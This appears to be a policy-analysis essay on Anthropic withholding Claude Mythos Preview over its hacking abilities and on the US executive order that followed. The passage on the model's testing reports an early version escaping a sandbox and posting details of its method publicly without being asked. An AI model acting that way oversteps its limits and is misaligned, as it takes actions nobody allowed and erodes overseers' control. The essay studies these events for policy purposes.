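The alarm of 2023 arguably produced institutions. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, leading companies had publicly accepted that they should test new models for dangerous abilities, and the government was building the expertise to do the same. Commerce carried out a mandatory survey, which goes well beyond the speeches and inquiries that usually follow a public scare. When the Trump administration wanted models tested, it already had an office with trained staff.

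The surviving measures, however, placed no obligation on developers. CAISI had no power to compel them, and the commitments left each company to judge itself. The one firm federal duty ended on the first day of a new presidency. The evidence therefore favours the view that the binding rules were too weakly anchored to outlast an election.

Days after the July announcement, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published comments by its researcher Michael Depp, who observed that the administration had relied mostly on non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would require Congress. The next day, the Senate Judiciary Committee held its fifth AI hearing of the year. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) described "bipartisan unanimity" at the hearing on regulating the technology, but there was no such agreement on what a law should contain. Altman's proposal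 to license powerful models and Montgomery's proposal to regulate risky uses would have needed different statutes, and Congress passed neither.

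## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos Preview early in 2026, no federal rule required it to report its safety tests or seek permission before selling the model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use Mythos. By then, its staff had been using the model for six weeks, US officials had known about it for around a month, and the public had learned its name from a leak.

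### From internal use to announcement

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, early results during training suggested that Mythos would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to check that Mythos would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

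Testing then showed how well the model could hack. In one exercise, an early version was told to break out of a sandbox, a computer cut off from most of the internet, and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic considered the final version its best-behaved model so far, but thought it probably carried a greater risk of harmful behaviour than any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos mainly because of what other people might do with the model's hacking skills.

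Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos AI driven cybersecurity risks already here* (2026), published on 10 April, reported that Anthropic had warned US officials about the model at least a month before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that the private warnings had reached top officials, and that Anthropic was telling them Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

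The public first heard of Mythos on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an open online data store, among nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of every other model in hacking ability and planned to give defenders early access so that they could strengthen their software first. Anthropic therefore had the main features of its April decision in place at least twelve days before announcing it.

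Officials therefore had a head start of weeks over the public, which does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic withheld Mythos from its ordinary customers, including the businesses and programmers who could buy its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It kept using Mythos itself and gave it to outside testers, including government bodies. Others could use it only if they were admitted to Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

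Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud-computing providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

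Anthropic monitored participants for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because defenders testing a system often have to do what an attacker would do. For generally available models, it planned to block clearly malicious requests, such as those to write a computer worm, and most requests to build attacks.

Anthropic chose the participants, and some omissions were surprising. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main US cyber-defence agency, had no access even though some other agencies did. Some security experts and open-source developers wanted a general release so that every defender could search for flaws. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune he was most struck by how much everyone depended on a few private companies that do not answer to the public.

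The restriction also failed almost at once. On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private online chat group had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. They reportedly gained access with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with contract workers. To keep a model from the public, both the developer and its suppliers need good security.

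On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to include about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It reported that the first participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to applications from security professionals.

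### A decision outside the company's own rules

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy is Anthropic's published rules for managing severe risks from its models, and a new version had taken effect in February. Under that version, the company assessed whether Mythos could help people make known chemical or biological weapons or invent new ones, cause serious harm through its own misbehaviour, or greatly speed up sensitive research. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. Anthropic did not include hacking in that assessment and covered it in a separate chapter.

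The footnote means that Anthropic could have put Mythos on sale without breaking its own policy. A written rule would have shown outsiders which test result led to the withholding and what would have to change before a release. Without one, Anthropic could lift the restriction whenever it judged its safeguards good enough, and nobody outside could check that judgement against a standard. The companies' 2023 promises to the White House covered testing models for hacking ability but not withholding a model that had it.

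Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is weak evidence that voluntary commitments work, because the company did more than it had promised. A government that wanted the same restraint from the next developer, or from Anthropic a year later, had no commitment to cite.

### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker might be able to use. An exploit is a working method for using that flaw, for example to crash a computer or take control of it. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, because building one takes skill and often requires combining several flaws to get past modern software's layers of protection. A flaw unknown to the software's makers is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

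Opus 4.6 could already find software flaws but was poor at exploiting them. Mythos could often do both without help, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical report. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this and attributes the skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers would reach the same point without trying to. A later report, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), describes the model's ability to build exploits as a primary reason for its limited release.

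The best-known discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it cost less than $20,000 and also found several dozen other problems. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

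Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, with some in every major operating system and web browser. It had checked only a sample by hand. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave 89 percent of them the same severity rating as the model had.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. They covered a set of hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares the main results from Anthropic and AISI with those of earlier models.

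| Test | Mythos Preview | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits built from known Firefox flaws (Carlini and colleagues) | 181, in 250 attempts | 2 in several hundred attempts (Opus 4.6) |
| Fully patched programs completely taken over, from about 7,000 starting points (Carlini and colleagues) | 10 | 0 (Opus 4.6) |
| Expert-level hacking puzzles solved (AISI) | 73 percent | None by any model before April 2025 |
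| Simulated network attack, average steps completed (AISI) | 22 of 32 | 16 of 32 (Opus 4.6) |
| Simulated network attack, full completions (AISI) | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

AISI's simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version in May, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three. AISI had estimated in February that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's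 GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-off jump.

The most useful evidence from ordinary work came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, because its engineers had to confirm and fix what the model found. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws identified by Mythos, compared with 22 fixes that Opus 4.6 had led to in an earlier release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

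Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. It also said that it does not usually build exploits to check whether a flaw is usable in practice, and that one serious flaw is rarely enough to break into Firefox. Its engineers had also greatly improved the software that directs the models and filters their reports, so the rise from 22 to 271 reflects better methods as well as a better model.

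### The case against Anthropic's claims

Sceptics had good reason to question the significance of the 181 Firefox exploits. Opus 4.6 had already found the underlying flaws, so Mythos only had to exploit them, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos took full control in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The 181 exploits therefore show that Mythos could reliably exploit a few promising flaws, but give little indication of how many different ones it could exploit.

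Some critics went further and misread the system card as showing that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat Mythos in the repeat test. Sonnet improved on its own earlier score, but Mythos still did best. Across both tests, Mythos exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

Later tests on other flaws support Anthropic's general claim. ExploitBench measures how much control a model can gain from 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, with the standard protections on. Mythos reached the highest level of control on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a professional security tester.

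The most widespread objection was that cheap models could do the same work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Anthropic had presented the discovery of one, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, as a major success, and all eight models spotted it. Only one model fully explained the other, a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws, and argues that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model.

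Fort's models had a much easier task than Mythos because they received the faulty section of code, and the OpenBSD question included a hint about the kind of mistake to look for. Most of them also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, and such false alarms would have wasted much of a maintainer's time. When the security company Semgrep gave leading models only the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. AISLE's *System Over Model* answered part of this objection by reporting that small models had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw while scanning the code without hand-picked extracts, but it did not report the same for OpenBSD. Fort also accepts that Mythos stood apart in building the actual exploit, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

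The result from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was more awkward for Anthropic. Mythos reported five problems, but only one was a real flaw, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools at finding flaws and called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl is small, and programmers and other AI tools had already searched it heavily, which may partly explain why Mythos found so little. However, AISLE later reported that curl's maintainers had confirmed 12 more vulnerabilities. Mythos apparently missed some of them, unless they were in newer code.

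*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the broadest outside review of the evidence and helps to reconcile these results. It combined about fifteen hacking tests and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the previous trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13. Some earlier comparisons had shown GPT-5.5 roughly level with Mythos, but several of them used an early version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

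Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch thought the practical advantage of Mythos was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. That seems the fairest reading, and it doesn't weaken Anthropic's main safety argument, since attackers need exploits to use the flaws they find.

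Critics also object that developers have fixed few of the reported flaws. At the announcement, developers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found, so outsiders could not inspect the rest. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some unreleased findings so it could later prove it had them. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, only about 10 percent of the discovered flaws had been disclosed to anyone and less than 1 percent had been fixed. Garrity also found that Mythos rated about 90 percent of its discoveries as high severity, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to closer to 60 percent.

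Repairs could be slow even if the flaws are real, because validating and fixing them is mostly human work. Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write and review its fixes. But the gap in severity ratings is a reason to discount Anthropic's totals, and the slow repair rate weakens the case for the whole programme. Anthropic withheld Mythos to give defenders time before others had similar models, which in June it expected within 6 to 12 months. Finding flaws in that time doesn't help defenders unless they also fix them.

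David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, invoked the boy who cried wolf. GPT-2 was a precedent for suspecting exaggeration, since the misuse OpenAI feared never appeared on a large scale while it was holding the model back. But OpenAI had mostly warned of what people might do with convincing text, whereas by May a British government laboratory had watched Mythos take over simulated networks and Mozilla had repaired hundreds of real flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who advises AISLE, had called the announcement marketing hype, but in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) he called the Firefox total "an extraordinary number".

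### Why Anthropic did it

Caution explains much of what Anthropic did. The company warned officials before the public knew of the model, limited participants to defensive work, and gave up sales to most of its customers. The leaked draft contained the same security reasoning, but Anthropic had written it for publication, so it is weaker evidence of the company's motives than a private memo would be.

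The draft is better evidence for a motive that Anthropic left out of the April announcement, the cost of running the model. The draft described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve" and said the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic may have been unable to supply Mythos to everyone in April even if it had thought the model harmless. Cost can explain a delay or a high price, but not why paying participants could use the model only for cybersecurity.

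Marketing is hard to separate from caution here, as it was with GPT-2. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Mythos, free at first. The leaked files also included plans for a retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude features. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that the company confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in the week or so before it released Fable 5, the public version of a later model, on 9 June. These facts show that Anthropic stood to gain from the attention, but not that it exaggerated to get it.

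The timing of that release raises a question about how firm the safety reasoning was. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Seven days later it put Fable 5 on sale with new safeguards. It may have finished them that week, or the earlier statement may have been too pessimistic. Either way, customers and officials had little chance to examine the safeguards before the restriction ended.

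The evidence that Anthropic wanted influence in Washington is circumstantial. It was in court with the government, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and it had an obvious interest in becoming useful again. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned continuing talks with US officials, offered to help them assess the dangers of AI models, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. But a company worried only about cyberattacks would probably have briefed the same people, and no public document or testimony appears to show that influence was the aim. The briefings did give Anthropic something to discuss with the Trump administration, even though Trump had publicly told every federal agency in late February to phase out its products.

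## From a hands-off policy to Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable hacking models before other organisations get them. Participation is voluntary, but the order was a marked change for this administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Trump had nearly signed a similar order on 21 May 2026, but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

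### Banks, agencies and the White House

On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to defend their systems. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so they could come at short notice. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

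Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's leaked draft shows that by 26 March the company was already planning a limited release, so the withholding may not have been the joint decision that Hassett's words suggest. Officials knew about the model by then and could have influenced the plan, but Hassett gave no details.

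Other parts of the government wanted to use Mythos. The model could show the Energy and Treasury departments weaknesses in the electric grid and the financial system, which they help protect. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use it despite the Pentagon dispute, and the office said it was looking into it. One official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" but thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

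On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles had become involved because of complaints from across the government, and that she wanted to hear Amodei out and find a way forward. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate and described the meeting as productive. The White House said they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for the challenges of scaling the technology. Anthropic still had enemies in the administration. One complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", but conceded that this was working.

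Vance had also become worried, partly because of a White House briefing on the new models. The fullest account, the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026), describes an April call on which he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX that the models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, because local governments could not cope with the resulting attacks.

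The date of that call is uncertain, and there may have been two calls. The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent had questioned technology executives a week before Anthropic released Mythos. But TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places Vance's call two weeks after the release, in the week when Bloomberg revealed that outsiders had got into Mythos. The guest lists also differ. CNBC's included the heads of two security companies, while the Journal's included Elon Musk.

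### The objection to wider access

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to more organisations, and the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026), reported that the plan would have added roughly 70 organisations, bringing the total to about 120. An administration official confirmed the figure of 70 to Bloomberg, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) mentioned only an expansion "to 120 companies", a figure readers could easily mistake for the number of companies added.

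The Journal's figures imply about 50 existing users, but several outlets reported about 40, probably because they left out Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners.

Officials gave two reasons for objecting, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion*. More users would mean more chances for misuse, and outsiders had already gained access to the model once. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to add users without slowing the service for government staff. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint".

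The second reason shows that the government was protecting its own supply as well as the public. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, was already using Mythos. Axios reported that in the last week of April the White House was holding "table reads" with companies to go over possible guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Officials therefore wanted Mythos used more widely within the government while they resisted expanding access to others.

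Officials appear to have relied on persuasion. The Journal wrote that they had "asked" Anthropic to hold off, and the reports mention no legal authority for the request. Anthropic waited about a month, then announced about 150 new participants on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It is unclear whether officials had withdrawn their objection by then.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and officials. In the extract quoted by Platformer, the options included a formal government review of new models, perhaps similar to one Britain was developing. The same week, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described a separate plan from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in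 the White House. Under that plan, the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models before federal, state or local governments used them.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Days later CAISI took down the page announcing the agreements. Its staff had been told to remove it but not why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

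Hassett then made the plans sound much stricter. On 6 May he said on television that future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe and effective. A similar system for AI would have gone further than even Biden's reporting rule by letting the government block releases.

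Wiles replied on X that day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". A former Trump White House official complained of "whiplash" in The Hill's *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026).

The officials disagreed about who should do the testing and how strict it should be. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. Economic and technology advisers feared product delays, and security officials feared a major attack. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent pressed for an order because he thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and finance. The Journal reported a different complaint,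 that Cairncross was keeping too much control over Mythos and the government's response.

Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still co-chaired a council of presidential advisers. He argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the United States should strengthen its computer systems rather than concentrate on what American laboratories did. Trump's trip to China in mid-May added to the delay.

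### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

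Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Musk denied killing the order. The evidence of Sacks' role is stronger, since a senior White House official told Politico that a call from Sacks had "derailed" it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Sacks had attended briefings on the draft earlier that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it.

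Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary reviews would work like a licence in practice, slow releases, and be easy for a future administration to make compulsory. He also told Trump that laboratories were already sharing models with the government without an order. His fear of compulsion had a precedent in Biden's 2023 order, but a future president could issue a compulsory order whether or not Trump had signed a voluntary one. Frazier and Rozenshtein replied that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still get access to models through private channels, on terms set case by case.

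Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system, while some other companies wanted to cut the government's 90 days of early access to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. One industry source questioned why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws that cybersecurity agencies usually handle. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and among Vance's staff, although the head of the council and Vance had both called for action, publicly or privately.

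Trump's supporters were divided too, and the order had critics on both sides. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked for compulsory testing in a letter. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its poll deserves some caution.

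White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed the order again on 1 June, and Trump signed it the next day without a ceremony.

### What changed between May and June

News reports called the June order "narrowed" or "scaled-back". In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) compared the order with the leaked May draft and found that the main change was a cut in the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30. Lennett considered the two texts otherwise nearly identical.

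According to a source in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period, kept the system voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had also pressed for a clause against licensing. However, the May draft was already voluntary, dealt with "covered frontier models" and included that clause, so Trump did not obtain these three points by cancelling the ceremony. Sacks may have won them in earlier negotiations or fought off attempts to remove them in the final days.

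Trump therefore signed most of the order he had called an obstacle twelve days earlier. Developers and officials lost little time to the delay, but it showed that a few phone calls could stop an order several departments had spent weeks negotiating.

### What the order contains

The longest part of the order covers the government's own computers and the country's infrastructure. Section 3, the most important section for developers, gives officials 60 days to do two things, according to the text in the Federal Register.

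First, they must create a classified set of tests that measures the hacking ability of AI models, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, though it is not entirely clear from the wording whether this means setting the threshold, deciding which models pass it, or both. Commerce, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in the overall project, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult on the determination.

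In July 2025 the White House treated testing mainly as work for the Commerce Department. By June 2026 the NSA, an intelligence agency, had the deciding role and the Treasury had a leading one. Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts this kind of shift in authority.

Biden's order based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer could calculate in advance. Trump's order relies on tests of the dangerous ability itself, so it would also cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking. But the tests are secret, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Secrecy may be hard to avoid, since publishing detailed tests could show an adversary which attacks American officials fear most.

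Second, officials must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The last item would give officials a regular role in decisions like the one they had disputed in April, when Anthropic wanted to add 70 organisations to its list. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried about this discretion and told the Associated Press that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

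The order calls for confidentiality and protection of the developer's intellectual property during this access, but it also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer worried about leaks would therefore need a separate agreement.

Section 2 gives the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies and infrastructure operators that choose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify reported flaws, and decide which to fix first. This addresses the slow repairs that had weakened Project Glasswing. CISA must also make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. Vance had worried about similar places in April. The order provides no new money, but it directs the budget office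 to look for existing grants that could help.

The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) noted a similar provision in the May draft and contrasted the criminal penalties for users with the voluntary terms for the companies that build the models. The penalties came from existing law.

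The clause on licensing is narrower than some of its supporters suggested. Sacks praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters. The clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore could not use section 3 to justify a licence, but the clause does not stop it from using a power Congress has granted in another law, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act.

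### When the 30 days begin

Many reports described the period incorrectly. O'Brien wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month "before their public release", and The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) had said the same of the 90 days in the May draft. In both versions, the period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner and gets access first.

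The difference matters most when a developer releases a model in stages. Anthropic's launch partners had access to Mythos by 7 April. If the framework had existed and Anthropic had chosen to offer the government the full 30 days before partner access, government access would have begun around 8 March, when few people outside the company knew that Mythos existed. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, officials could have had to wait until months after dozens of companies had the model.

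The order does not say when the thirty-day period starts for a developer that releases a model straight to the public without trusted partners. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still act consistently with the order. The officials designing the framework could settle such details, but only with the agreement of companies that were free not to take part.

### Which part of the Mythos episode moved the government?

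*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials drafted the order because models such as Mythos had made them more aware of security risks. The dates fit, and officials discussed Mythos constantly in April and May, but this evidence does not show that the withholding caused the change. Anthropic had built a dangerous model, warned officials about it and refused to sell it widely, and any of these could have had an effect. The table lists five explanations and the evidence to expect if each were right.

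| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model's capability alarmed officials | They act after briefings or tests, and treat equally capable models alike |
| Banks were alarmed | Banks or financial officials press first, and the Treasury gains authority |
| A security framework was already coming | The main parts of the order appear in plans from before Mythos |
| White House personnel changed | Policy moves when people leave or return, whatever the models can do |
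| The withholding was a costly signal: giving up sales made Anthropic's warning credible | Officials cite the restraint, and worry less about equally capable models on general sale |

The dates rule out public alarm as the original cause. Anthropic had briefed officials by about early March, and Bessent and Powell met with the banks on the day of the announcement. If CNBC's date is right, Vance and Bessent had questioned executives a week earlier.

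The capability explanation fits these early moves well. Vance became alarmed after a briefing, which is the closest this case comes to the personal experience Kingdon described. Agencies then used Mythos themselves, so they did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims. Even Sacks, who rejected talk of an "existential threat", accepted that models would soon have advanced hacking abilities and that the country needed to prepare. Officials generally said they were concerned about what such models could do to banks, hospitals and power supplies.

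OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a useful test because it was nearly as capable as Mythos, but OpenAI released it. In the British government's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts and Mythos finished three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one is weak evidence that Mythos is more capable. OpenAI released a version with safeguards to the public and versions with fewer restrictions to security professionals it had vetted.

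Officials treated the two models alike in some ways. Bessent urged the administration to take both seriously, and OpenAI consulted the administration before previewing its most advanced hacking model. The June order covers any model that passes the NSA's threshold, whether or not its developer plans to withhold it.

Officials opposed Anthropic's plan to add users but, Kahn reported, had not applied the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded its programme. The difference in treatment continued after the order. On 22 June OpenAI updated its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 had scored 83.8 percent. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it was unclear why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic faced government restrictions, and that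 the White House had not responded to questions.

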